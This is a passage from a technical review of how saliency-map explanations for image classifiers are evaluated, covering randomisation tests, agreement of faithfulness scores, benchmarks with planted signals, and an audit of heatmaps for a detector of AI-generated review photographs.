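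Comparing how disordered a map's histogram is before and after randomisation stops noise from scoring well, since a random map is equally disordered both times. But the score only measures a change in the spread of values, because a histogram doesn't record their positions. Shuffling a linear model's weights among the pixels, for example, shuffles its gradient map in the same way. The model now relies on different pixels and the map correctly shows this, yet the histogram is identical and the score is zero.

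Hedström and colleagues tried ten saliency methods and a random map on four combinations of network and dataset. No method ranked first on all four, and the rankings often differed sharply from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. In some cases, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below the random map, which contains no information about the model.

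They also checked how reliable the three tests were. A reliable test should give stable results when the image or the weights change slightly, and different results when they change drastically. They combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1 and measured it in 16 settings. One of the two repaired tests scored best in every setting, but the averages over the settings were close:

| Test | Average reliability | Settings in which it was best |
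|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.65 | 9 |
| Smoothed | 0.62 | 7 |
| Original | 0.61 | 0 |

Each repaired test also did worse than the original in four settings. Reliability in this sense doesn't show that a test measures faithfulness, since a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is as consistent as an accurate one.

### Changing the maps so that they pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed the maps instead of the test. Gradient times input often marks the same pixels for many labels, so they make the labels compete. They compute a map for every label and keep a pixel only if the chosen label gives it the highest positive score or the lowest negative score. All other pixels become zero. Here is an example with three possible digits, where the network has chosen "3":

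| Pixel | Score for "3" | Score for "5" | Score for "7" | Value in the final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Comparing scores between labels makes sense only if they are on the same scale. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the image by $\lambda$ multiplies every class score by $\lambda$. Differentiating $S_c(\lambda x) = \lambda S_c(x)$ at $\lambda = 1$ gives

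$$x \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x} = S_c(x)$$

so each label's pixel scores add up to its class score. With bias terms this holds only roughly, but on a VGG-19 the sums still rose almost in a straight line with the class scores.

No label has an advantage in a random network, so Gupta and Arora estimate that each pixel is kept with probability $1/k$ for $k$ labels. Because their rule keeps both the highest positive scores and the lowest negative ones, the probability should be about $2/k$ if the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is still only 0.2% of the pixels, which leaves the map almost blank.

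In their example maps, randomising any layer of the VGG-19 made the bird disappear from the competitive maps but left it visible in the gradient times input maps. Competition also removed much of the bird from LRP maps. On a network that had memorised shuffled MNIST labels, competition removed the outline of the digit.

A nearly blank map is useful to someone looking for faults, since it shows that the network is broken. But passing the randomisation test is now weak evidence of faithfulness, because the competition would blank out most of a random network's map even if the original scores were poor. The competition can also remove real evidence from a trained network's map. In the example, pixel B adds 0.4 to the score for "3", but the final map gives it zero because it supports "5" slightly more. The competitive map therefore shows which pixels favour one label over all the others, and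 these can differ from the pixels that the label's own score depends on.

### What the score can still decide

Despite these objections, a method still fails if it gives exactly the same map for a trained network and a completely random one, provided the researcher has tried tasks on which the two networks rely on different parts of the image. An edge map fails on every task, while guided backpropagation does not. The maps from all ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so a test for any change at all would not have excluded any of the methods.

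The size of the change is much harder to interpret. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) ran the original test and both repairs on Grad-CAM at different stages of training. All the scores were zero or very small. If the scores are read as similarities, Grad-CAM did almost perfectly on the original and smoothed tests, but the paper concludes that the tests are unsuitable for it and suggests that noise is the cause. Noise is a doubtful explanation because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and one of the tests averages noise away. The scores may instead be low because Grad-CAM, which keeps only positive values, often produced a blank map for the random network. The paper also treats a low score on the efficient test as good, although Hedström and colleagues designed it so that a high score is good.

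Researchers still use these tests. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the weight test as a measure of fidelity. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, used the efficient version but noted that it isolates the influence of the learned weights. The study also compared the maps of two classes on the same trained network. This checks whether a map is specific to a class without altering the model, though two classes can share evidence. For example, the same ears may be the strongest evidence for both "husky" and "wolf".

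## Whether faithfulness scores agree with one another

Researchers can't check a deletion score or an AOPC against the true importance of every pixel, but they can check whether such scores are consistent. A bathroom scale that shows 60 kg one minute and 75 kg the next must be wrong at least once, whatever the person weighs. Psychologists, who have the same problem with personality tests, call a test reliable if its results are consistent and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone isn't enough.

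Tomsett and colleagues applied this idea to faithfulness scores in 2019. They looked for three kinds of agreement:

- **Between images:** a score should rank the saliency methods in a similar order on every image.
- **Between saliency methods:** the methods should do well and badly on the same images.
- **Between scores:** two scores that are both meant to measure faithfulness should give similar results for the same maps.

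### Measuring agreement between images

For agreement between images, they used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to compare examiners. Each image acts as an examiner who ranks the saliency methods:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, though there is no strict cut-off.

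One measure of disagreement is the squared difference in rank. Suppose the same one of three maps ranks first on two images, but the other two maps swap places. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3. Two ranks drawn at random from a large set of such rankings have an average squared difference of 4/3. If the average over all pairs of images is also 2/3, alpha is 1 − (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5. With many images and no ties, this alpha is almost the same as the average rank correlation between two images' rankings.

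### One network, four methods and an edge map

Tomsett and colleagues used a small convolutional network that classified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 86% accuracy. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives only positive values) and DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. They used an edge map as a control.

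They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, filled them with either the mean colour or random colours, and calculated the AOPC. They did this with the most relevant pixels first and again with the least relevant first. Another score removes one pixel at a time, restoring it before removing the next, and correlates the drops in output with the map's values:

$$F(x) = \text{corr}_i\big(E_i(x),\; S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with pixel } i \text{ replaced})\big)$$

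Here are the alphas, with 100 pixels removed for the AOPC:

| Score | Mean colour, with edge map | Mean colour, without edge map | Random colours, with edge map | Random colours, without edge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha in the study was 0.48. For comparison, two rankings of five maps have a correlation of 0.5 if they differ only by swapping the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth. The 0.48 depended partly on the edge map, which ranked low on most images. Without the edge map, alpha fell to 0.37, so the rankings of the four real methods were less consistent across images.

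### Why the ranking reversed

When the team removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input had the best AOPC, a faithfulness score, if the fill was the mean colour, and DeepSHAP had the best if the fill was random colours. When the team removed the least relevant pixels first, the edge map, which is made without the model, did best along with deep Taylor decomposition, and gradient times input did worst, whichever fill the team used.

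Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons why edge-like maps do well when the least relevant pixels are replaced first but badly when the most relevant are. The first is that these maps give low values to large areas of even colour. In a photograph of an aeroplane, for example, an edge map would rank the clear sky lowest. Replacing the sky with the mean colour removes little that helps to identify the aeroplane, so the output stays high. The second is that filling an edge with one colour changes its contrast but leaves the line visible. Random colours break up the line better, and both edge-like maps did better with them when the most relevant pixels were replaced first.

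The other reason is that gradient times input and DeepSHAP assign negative values to evidence against the class. Removing the least relevant pixels first therefore meant starting with the most negative ones, which should raise the network's confidence. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the test images, so its confidence could hardly rise on those. Both methods did worse than a random order over the whole test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or less.

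The two orders also conflicted from image to image. For each method, the AOPCs from the two orders were positively correlated across images, with correlations ranging from 0.11 for the edge map to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. A high AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other, so DeepSHAP tended to score well in one order on the same images where it scored badly in the other. This could happen if the model loses confidence quickly on some images no matter what is removed.

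The single-pixel score has a slightly negative correlation (−0.09 to −0.22) with the least-relevant-first AOPC. Tomsett and colleagues also count this as a sign of inconsistency, but lower is better for that AOPC, so the negative sign indicates very weak agreement.

They found that these scores can be inconsistent, but warn that one model and one task can't show how consistent the scores are in general. They advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own models and data.

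### Should the images agree?

A score can have a low alpha without being faulty. Examiners in psychology assess the same person, but each image has its own set of maps. One method may really be better on frogs and another on trucks, in which case even a perfect score would rank the methods differently on different images.

The average ranking of methods can also be stable when the ranking varies from image to image. With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals around Tomsett and colleagues' average AOPCs were too narrow to see on most of their graphs. A low alpha matters more to someone who has to rely on a single map, such as a doctor reading one scan, because the method with the best average may not have produced the best map of that scan.

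A high alpha can be misleading too. A score that simply rewarded smoothness could rank the blurriest map first on every image and reach an alpha of 1. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found something similar when they applied the same consistency checks to scores that need no fill. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from the class to explain and two from other classes. A score called precision measures the share of a map's positive weight that falls on the two photographs of the right class. These are its alphas for eight saliency methods:

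| Photographs | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Two of the ResNet-50 values are above 0.65, so a consistent ranking is possible, but consistency depended on the network and how easily it could tell the classes apart.

Another of their scores, sensitivity, measures how much of the map's weight in the two photographs of the right class is positive. For the four methods that can give negative values, sensitivity had an alpha of 0.98 on the mountain dogs with ResNet-50, while precision had an alpha of only 0.24. Fresz and colleagues regard the generally higher alphas of scores such as sensitivity as an advantage.

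However, a map whose weight is 90% positive everywhere has a sensitivity of 0.9 even if it doesn't distinguish the two breeds. One of the four methods, B-cos, gives hardly any negative values, while integrated gradients gives positive and negative values in roughly equal amounts. The methods' ranking may have been so consistent across images because sensitivity mostly reflected their balance of positive and negative values.

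### Testing scores with maps that ignore the model

A more direct way to check a score is to apply it to maps that can't be faithful. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues did this in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, using random noise, an edge map and a centred blob, which they call dummy methods. They compared these dummy methods with nine saliency methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, using another ResNet-50. Six of the 14 scores they tested were meant to measure faithfulness.

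None of the six scores consistently ranked all three controls low. With ResNet-50, random noise did well on pixel flipping, which is essentially the deletion test, and on selectivity, which removes patches instead of pixels. The centred blob ranked best or worst, depending on the dataset, on a score that measures how steadily the output rises as more relevant pixels appear.

Stassin and colleagues expected a reliable score to rank all three controls last. That is too strict for the blob and the edge map, since either could mark the evidence better than a poor saliency method does. The good results for random noise are harder to justify, because noise contains no information about the image or the model. Noise may have done well because masking scattered pixels disrupts a network more than masking a compact region. Consistent with this, Stassin and colleagues say that speckled gradient maps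 usually beat other maps on pixel flipping and selectivity, and they advise using these scores only to compare maps of a similar kind.

They also measured how far the scores agreed about the maps. They averaged each map's results over the images and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's correlation. If $p$ pairs of maps are in the same order in both rankings, $q$ pairs are in opposite orders and there are no ties, then

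$$\tau = \frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

When removed pixels were filled with black, no two faithfulness scores had a significant correlation in all three experiments. The two that agreed most on ImageNet were the single-pixel correlation and a version of it that removes groups of pixels, with a $\tau$ of 0.82 on ResNet-50 and 0.73 on VGG-16. Two scores for how concentrated a map is had correlations between 0.94 and 1, but they can agree much more easily because both use only the map's values and never test the model.

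### Two answers about the fill

Stassin and colleagues repeated the faithfulness tests on ResNet-50 and ImageNet with black, white and two kinds of random fill. The selectivity rankings stayed similar across fills, with correlations above 0.85. But for pixel flipping, some correlations between fills were below 0.2, so more than 40% of the pairs of maps changed order. They recommend using several fills.

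Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On ImageNet, they compared results for the same score using three different fills: the mean colour, a blur and random values. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, and from 0.75 to 0.87 for most-relevant-first deletion. They concluded that different fills give largely redundant information and that researchers should choose one suitable fill at the start.

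The studies measured different things. Gevaert and colleagues took one method at a time and checked whether it did well on the same images with each fill. Stassin and colleagues checked whether the fills ranked the methods in the same order. Both results can be true at once, as these invented drops in output show:

| Image | Map A, grey fill | Map B, grey fill | Map A, blur | Map B, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
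| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each map's scores put the images in the same order with both fills, so the correlation across images is 1. But map A scores better than map B on every image with the grey fill and worse on every image with the blur. Someone choosing between methods needs to compare the maps on the same image, so a high correlation across images does not justify testing only one fill.

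The studies also seem to conflict over the order of removal. Tomsett and colleagues found that most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first scores disagree. Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between the two and concluded that one is enough. Their formulas measure the output that remains, which should be low when the most relevant features are removed first and high when the least relevant are, so a negative correlation would mean that the two orders agree. But if they first reversed some scores so that higher was always better, a negative correlation would mean that the orders disagree, and dropping one would hide the disagreement.

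### Beating random noise on eight datasets

Gevaert and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, testing more than a dozen saliency methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets, which ranged from MNIST digits to ImageNet photographs. For every score, they used a paired t-test across the images to compare each method with random noise. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 14 methods and an overall threshold of 0.01, for example, each p-value must be below about 0.0007.

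Even with this correction, most methods beat noise on nearly all the scores for MNIST. But noise is easy to beat there, because removing pixels in random order mostly removes black background, while following any map that marks the digit removes the strokes first. Ranking pixels by brightness would probably beat noise too. Gevaert and colleagues suggest an edge map as a harder control but leave it to future work.

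On photographs, coarse maps, such as those from Grad-CAM and LIME, did better on some faithfulness scores, while finely detailed maps, such as those from DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, did better on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of map may need different tests.

The best-scoring method also changed with the dataset. DeepSHAP beat the much faster DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images by most scores, but on MNIST, DeepLIFT won on most images by almost all scores. XRAI passed the weight randomisation test on MNIST, the only dataset its developers had used for that test, but failed it on others. A published ranking may therefore not hold for a different model or dataset.

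Some of the inconsistency comes from random sampling within a score. Sensitivity-n, for example, removes random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the map's values for those pixels. A large photograph has so many possible sets that 100 of them are a tiny sample. Gevaert and colleagues instead divided each image into about 100 segments and removed random groups of them. They calculated both versions 100 times on the same images and compared the signal-to-noise ratio $\mu^2/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the repeated results and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. On the three datasets with large photographs, the segment version had a much higher ratio and a higher alpha.

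For new projects, they recommend trying many scores on a small number of images and keeping the scores that have a high alpha and don't duplicate each other. In their ImageNet example, they used 64 images and discarded every score with an alpha below 0.3. Filtering by alpha removes erratic scores but may keep ones that are consistent for the wrong reason.

Impact coverage had the highest alphas in their study. It measures how well the map's highest values overlap a small pattern that is designed to fool the network and pasted onto the photograph. Such patterns usually have strong contrast, so Gevaert and colleagues warn that a method that just marks high-contrast areas would probably score well. It could do so on every image, which would raise alpha without making impact coverage a better measure of faithfulness.

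## Tests on models whose evidence is known

When faithfulness scores disagree, researchers can test saliency maps on networks they have set up so that they know part of what the output depends on. They can plant a signal in the training images, confirm that the network relies on it, and check whether the maps mark it. They can also build the network so that part of the image cannot affect the output, and check whether the maps leave that part blank.

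### Planting a signal

A network may not use the signal that researchers planted for it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would have left the centre blank, and would have been marked wrong for this if the scoring assumed that the network used the objects in both places, as its designers intended.

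Researchers therefore have to change the signal and record what happens to the output. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text, in which researchers plant certain words as shortcuts, verify that the model uses them, and check whether the maps rank those words near the top. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, trains a separate classifier at each level, and uses a gap in accuracy to estimate how much each classifier depends on the block. Some benchmarks still don't verify that the model uses the planted signal. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, places geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes and assumes that the network relies on the shapes. That assumption is plausible, as was the one about the objects in the centre, but it still needs testing.

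The block in *Hide and Seek* is always in the same place, so a control map that marks that place in every image would find it without using the model. Placing the signal at random prevents this. A box of 10 × 10 pixels fits into a frame of 64 × 64 pixels in 3,025 positions, and it covers the middle pixel in only 100 of them, or 3.3%. A randomly chosen pixel would hit the box 2.4% of the time, so the centre control has almost no advantage over chance. Random placement works only for small objects, because very large ones cover the middle wherever they are placed. An edge map can still find a randomly placed object unless the images also contain other conspicuous objects that the model ignores.

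### SMERF: letters and boxes

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark with such distractions. Each image is black with up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small box of 4 × 4. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 12 combinations. The team controls what a network has to learn by choosing the correct answer for each combination.

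In the two simple rules, the answer depends on a single object. For example, it is 1 if the large box is present and 0 if it isn't. The five complex rules depend on combinations of objects. In one, the answer is 1 only if both boxes are present, while in others the letter matters only if a particular box is missing.

To check each network's reasoning, the team tested it on new images of every combination of objects. Comparing combinations that differ in one object shows whether that object changes the network's answer. The networks made no mistakes on the simple rules, and their lowest accuracy on any combination under the complex rules was 90%.

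The main score is the share of a map's total weight that falls on the relevant objects. Kim and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success.

| Methods | Simple rules, on average | Complex rules, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | Above 0.5 | Around 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | Above 0.5 | A larger drop |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, deconvolution | Low | Low |

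Even with the simple rules, adding an irrelevant object drew weight away from the relevant one. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. With the complex rules, only a variant of LRP did so, and only on the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every visible object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network had learned.

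The threshold of 0.5 is easier to reach for large objects. If the boxes are solid white and there is no letter, the large box contains 100 of the 116 white pixels. A map that copied the image would put 86% of its weight in the large box and would pass if that box was the relevant one.

The complex rules also raise the question of what the right answer is. Under one of them, the large box makes the answer 1 if the small box is there too, and 0 otherwise. If the large box is missing, the letter decides, with 0 for A and 1 for B. Here are two images without the small box:

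| Visible objects | Answer | Without the large box | Without the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large box and B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues treat the large box as the only relevant object in both images. That seems right for the second image, because only removing the box changes the answer. Under this rule, 13 of 15 methods and variants did worst on this combination, mostly because they marked the letter. In the first image, removing either object leaves the answer unchanged, so a network could reach the right answer from the A and the absence of a small box, without using the large box.

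Even in the second image, the network may still use the letter. B usually means 1 under this rule, so the B may raise the network's score while the large box lowers it by more. The letter would then affect the score without changing the answer, and a map that marked it would be partly right. Checking the answers can't rule this out, because they would be the same whether or not the network used the letter.

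### Regions that cannot matter

If a region of the image is disconnected from the model's output, no change to that region can alter the score. Its true relevance is therefore exactly zero, and any weight that a saliency map puts there is an error.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended their 2022 study, which uses this idea. They arrange four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and make a map for the class of one of them. As in the energy-based pointing game, the score is the share of the map's positive weight that falls on that photograph. A uniform map scores 0.25, and so does a blob in the middle of the grid, because both put equal weight on each photograph.

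In the ordinary version of the test, the network processes the whole grid. The team used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, but one dog in the grid might still raise the network's score for another dog's breed. A map that marks both dogs could therefore be faithful.

In the disconnected version, which they call DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier, so the other three photographs can't influence its score. The team also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

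| Method | Connected grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Poor at the input, good at the last convolutional layer | Almost perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Very poor at the input, good at the last convolutional layer | Marks both photographs of the class |
| LRP, main version tested | Good at every layer | Almost perfect |
| Occlusion | Better at later layers | Good |
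| RISE | Poor | Poor |

Grad-CAM fails because it averages the gradient over the whole grid before multiplying it by the activations. Suppose one channel detects goldfish, there is a goldfish in the top left and another in the bottom right, and the score depends only on the one in the top left:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
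| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | ¼ | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM puts half of its weight on a photograph of a fish that isn't connected to the classifier. Gradient times activation avoids this because the gradient is zero there. This also makes the almost perfect scores of the gradient methods less impressive, because these methods are guaranteed to put no weight on the disconnected photographs, and the test doesn't check where the weight falls within the connected one. Rao and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient.

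### Comparing methods at the same layer

On the connected grid, Grad-CAM seems far better than integrated gradients when researchers apply each in the usual way. But Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients explains the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the last convolutional layer, the difference largely disappeared, and gradient times input did about as well. When they applied Grad-CAM at the input, it mostly highlighted edges, and its median score on one network was below that of a uniform map.

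A wide enough blur also let integrated gradients at the input of VGG19 beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. Some of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from its coarseness and from having less of the network to explain.

LRP's lead depended on its settings. The main version passed only positive relevance back through the convolutional layers, and versions that gave negative contributions nearly equal weight did badly at the input. The score counts only positive attributions, which may favour the main version. Sixt and colleagues had criticised such positive-only rules for ignoring the later layers, and a high score here doesn't show that LRP avoids that problem. Rao and colleagues also show that LRP can give high relevance to pixels with no influence if someone rewrites the network in an equivalent form.

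### Does Grad-CAM really see through walls?

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) found the same fault in a different set-up. They trained a network that couldn't use the lower part of the image, and most methods in the Grad-CAM family still gave that part positive scores.

Yet Grad-CAM did well in a similar-looking test in *Do Explanations Explain?* by Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues. They used an ordinary ImageNet network and optimised two patches on a background of noise. One patch raised the score for a chosen class. The other raised the score for a different class and was meant to have no effect on the chosen class's score. The second patch's share of the total weight in the map, ideally 0, was 0.14 for Grad-CAM, 0.53 for integrated gradients and 0.84 for the plain gradient.

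The two results are compatible. Grad-CAM can tell apart regions that activate different channels but not regions that activate the same ones, and Khakzar and colleagues' patches probably activate different channels because they belong to different classes. The patch test is also less strict, because removing a patch that should have had no effect still changed the output by about 7% on average. If the pixels in a patch have opposite effects that cancel out, a gradient map can correctly mark them even though removing the whole patch changes nothing.

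### Artificial lesions in brain scans

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) added small round lesions to slices of real brain scans and trained networks to distinguish slices with two lesions from slices with none. They repeated this with the same lesions on a background of smooth artificial noise. The networks reached 94% accuracy on the scans and 98% on the noise.

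The plain gradient did relatively well on both backgrounds, although it scored low in SMERF. LRP did well on the scans but less well on the noise. Guided backpropagation mostly reproduced the background. Some methods, including the gradient, also marked lesions in slices that had none.

These differences did not show up in one common score, the area under the ROC curve, because nearly every method scored high on it. This score is the chance that a map ranks a randomly chosen lesion pixel above a randomly chosen background pixel. Since the lesions cover only about 0.6% of the image, a map can score 0.9 even when about 2,700 background pixels rank above all of the roughly 160 lesion pixels.

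Budding and colleagues put the lesions only in the top half of the image, so a control map that marked the upper brain would have had some advantage. In a 2023 follow-up, *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues scattered three to five lesions across the whole brain. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reused that design. The network had to distinguish regular from irregular lesions. Even on images that every network classified correctly, the quality of individual maps ranged from very good to very poor.

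The maps usually missed some of the lesions, but that may not be a fault. All the lesions in a slice are of the same type, so one is enough to give the answer. Oliveira and colleagues did not remove lesions one at a time to see which ones the network used.

### A network built by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by setting the weights themselves. Their main network counts the pixels of several colours and outputs the most common colour, so every coloured pixel has a known effect. Integrated gradients failed their test with a black reference input but passed when the reference was the background colour, which was only slightly lighter.

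They also used the network to test the removal tests. They ranked saliency methods by the known answer and by three removal tests, then correlated the rankings. They did this for two versions of the network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that reacts to them unpredictably:

| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
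| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This is direct evidence for the problem with fills. Unfamiliar colours alone were enough to make the insertion ranking unrelated to the true one.

### Do the results transfer?

Nobody uses a network that counts coloured pixels or detects white boxes outside these tests, and a saliency method that fails on one might do better on a network trained on photographs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

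The usual reply is that a method should at least handle the easy cases. Kim and colleagues regard their scores as a rough upper limit on what to expect in practice. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst scores fell further. Even with the simple rules, every method scored far below 0.5 on its worst combination. Scores also dropped from simple to complex rules with AlexNet and VGG16.

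This reply is convincing against a claim that a method works for any network, but less so when the failure depends on something unusual about the test. Grad-CAM's error with the two goldfish occurs only when the score ignores a region of the image, and in ordinary classifiers every region usually contributes. But Rao and colleagues got similar results when they cut only some of the connections, and they point out that a trained model may learn to rely on one fixed region. Good results on an artificial task are less likely than bad ones to carry over to real photographs, which present difficulties that the task left out.

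### Watermarks in 2026

The most serious challenge to the early successes comes from Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a network ranks a random dog picture and a random cat picture in the right order:

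| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first network clearly relied on the watermark, while the second was hardly affected by it. A faithful method should therefore give the watermark much more importance for the first network. All five methods tested, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for both networks. The difference between the two networks explained only 2–3% of the variation in that importance, while whether the test picture had a watermark explained at least 61%.

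The maps also highlighted the watermark for the third network, which was trained on images without watermarks. Clark and colleagues count this against the methods because the watermark carried no information about the class. But this doesn't make the maps unfaithful, because the watermark lowered the network's accuracy and so must have affected its output. The comparison between the first two networks is better evidence.

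Clark and colleagues then stored bright pixels as low numbers instead of high ones and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about as well, but one version of LRP and a relative of integrated gradients now gave the marked area less importance with the watermark than without it. Methods that multiply by the pixel values can produce this reversal. The team also used absolute values, which discard the signs that had allowed integrated gradients to pass the randomisation tests.

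*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports a more favourable result for LRP. It trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark on a growing share of the zebra pictures, then ranked 12 kinds of image segment by their average relevance. Every test picture had the watermark, so any change in the watermark's rank had to come from the network. At a 25% share, the watermark ranked about 2.3, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6%. At the highest share, it ranked about 1.5 and changed accuracy by 50%. The maps therefore responded to training, but the rank was a poor measure of how much the network relied on the watermark.

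The early verdict on the horse pictures with the source tag holds only in part. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that their model relied on the tag by cutting it out and pasting it onto a picture of a car. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and found that such a mark can light up in the heatmap whether or not the model relies on it, so the heatmap alone would have been weak evidence.

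## An audit of heatmaps for a detector of AI-made images

Researchers have to rely on controls and removal tests when nobody has planted the evidence in the images. In July 2026, Kuturin and colleagues used both to find out whether heatmaps could serve as evidence for the decisions of a detector of AI-made product photographs.

Online marketplaces approve refunds partly based on photographs that customers attach to reviews, and image generators have made such photographs easy to fake. A platform that rejects a photograph has to justify the decision if the customer appeals, but the detector supplies only a probability. A heatmap would give a human moderator specific regions of the image to cite.

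### Two versions of the detector

The team collected 169,751 real review photographs and made 16,776 fake ones with ten image generators. Their detector passes each image through Perception Encoder, an existing vision transformer, and calculates 44 pixel statistics. The team trained only a small network that turns the encoder's output and these statistics into a score.

An early model had mostly learned to tell file formats apart, because the real photographs were WebP files and the fakes were JPEGs. Its area under the precision–recall curve on new photographs was 0.9999, but this fell to 0.7254 when the team converted the fakes in the test set to WebP.

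Their first repair was to convert the fakes in the training set to WebP too. The new model learned to recognise traces of the team's own conversion instead, and the median probability it gave that a fake in its original format was AI-made was 0.0004. The second repair put real and fake photographs through the same final conversion. On files in their original format, this raised the area under the curve from 0.680 to 0.892, averaged over three training runs. The team selected a model trained with the second repair, but they had already tested heatmaps on one trained with the first, so the two sets of results can be compared.

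### Edited photographs, generated photographs and blur

The main run used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had inserted an object or repainted a region, each with a mask of the area the tool was told to change, and 60 images made entirely by AI. The team compared 18 maps: random noise, a centred blob, an edge map, nine published saliency methods and six of their own. They scored the other 17 maps by their advantage over the random map.

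For the removal test, they blurred the patches that a map ranked highest, in steps from 15% to 100% of the image. They recorded the detector's raw score for "AI-made", before its conversion to a probability, and scaled each drop by the full range between the intact photograph $x^{(0)}$ and the completely blurred one $x^{(L)}$:

$$d_k = \frac{f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})}{f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(L)})}$$

AOPC then averages these drops. An advantage of 0.1 means the average drop was larger than the random map's by a tenth of the full range.

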